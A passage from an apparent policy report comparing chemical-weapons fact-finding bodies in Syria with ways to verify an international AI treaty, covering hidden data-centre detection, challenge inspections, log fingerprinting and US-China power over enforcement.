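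The lack of victims may be an even bigger obstacle. The attacks in Syria left patients and witnesses, but a training run injures nobody, and outsiders might never encounter the model if B used it only internally. The fact-finders would have to wait for a whistleblower or an intelligence report.

Intelligence may miss smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that only a single analysis supports the claim that outsiders can detect a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, and that its own study did not examine active concealment closely. At the speed assumed for B's chips, a hidden cluster of that size would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, which might be long enough for an investigation, but it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in three days.

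Slow investigations are a general weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that AI develops quickly compared with diplomacy. In the months when a refused visa kept the DAT out of Syria, B's cluster could have completed several forbidden runs. A late finding would still have some value, because B might use the model for years and other states could respond with sanctions. But if the finished model was itself the danger, a late finding could not prevent it.

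The distribution of power is the hardest difference to design around. Nobody could put the United States or China under the kind of pressure that made Syria accept inspectors. The 2025 draft also has no equivalent of the OPCW's Conference, which was able to create the IIT over Russia's objections. Its only bodies are the Executive Council and a technical body whose decisions any Council member can veto. Council members also fund the regular budget, so either of the first two members could leave the inspectors short of money, much as unpaid American dues have hampered the OPCW.

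Penalties would have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that serious violators could face export controls and lose access to shared computing. This might deter a country that rents its chips from abroad, but would hardly deter one that owns much of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues defend the power they give the United States and China by arguing that no agreement would work without those two countries. That is probably true, but it makes their draft weakest against the two states most able to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the two would verify each other's enforcement.

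The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to very little. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their new dialogue had begun and they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

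### When each would work best

Ad hoc bodies make most sense when everyone knows where the data centre is and the dispute is about how it was used. Investigators then need records from several places, people who can explain them, and time to return with new questions. Members can also write the mandate after they know what has gone wrong. This matters more for AI than for chemistry, because a treaty's 2026 definition of a dangerous run might not cover those of 2030. Such a body may also be easier for the suspected state to accept, as the DAT was.

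Challenge inspections are better for finding an undeclared data centre. A building with thousands of chips and the equipment to power and cool them cannot disappear in five days. Inspectors might need only to confirm that it exists and count the chips, without reading any files. In this respect, a hidden data centre is a better target than most of Syria's hidden chemical sites would have been. The right of access would also exist before the crisis, so nobody would have to negotiate a mandate while the data centre kept operating.

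Quick inspections also matter because the draft treaty would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI facilities if they had credible evidence of a forbidden project. An inspection could prevent an attack on the wrong building. The strike on Barzah shows that governments may not wait for an inspection, but they would have less excuse for attacking first if inspectors could get in within a day.

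The strongest arrangement would combine bodies like those used in Syria with challenge inspections, and secure the evidence before anyone became suspicious. A permanent team would review declarations and receive a digital fingerprint of each large site's job logs every day. This is a short code calculated from a file, which reveals nothing useful about the contents but no longer matches if someone edits the file. B could still write false logs, but it could not change them undetected after A complained. The agreement could treat losing the original logs as a breach.

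When A complained on day 10, B would have to preserve its records immediately and admit inspectors within 24 hours, with no vote that B could block. The inspectors would count the chips, sample the running servers, and put copies of the logs under both sides' seals. They would not have to understand everything that week, because a fact-finding team could examine the sealed copies at B's site over the following months. An attribution team could then determine who was responsible, if that mattered. B might still complete a forbidden run elsewhere, but it would have much more trouble denying what this cluster had done.

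Software could do some of the reading and report only signs of a violation, which would protect B's code and customers. Scher points out that inspectors would need to know that the review had taken place and that nobody had manipulated the reviewing AI. Human investigators would also have to check a sample themselves, because the Hugging Face reviewers had trouble with their AI assistants.

This combination would require much more trust in the inspectorate than any government has yet offered. Even if the fingerprints were harmless, the permanent team would hold a detailed map of every member's computing power. The United States and China would probably remove the duty to admit inspectors without a veto before they changed anything else in a draft.

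States could try out the physical checks earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that methods for enforcing export controls, including on-site visits and video inspections of data centres, could serve as a test for broader AI agreements. Inspectors would gain practice in finding and counting chips before anyone asked to see a log. But the checks would show the United States where its exported chips were without giving China any information about American data centres.
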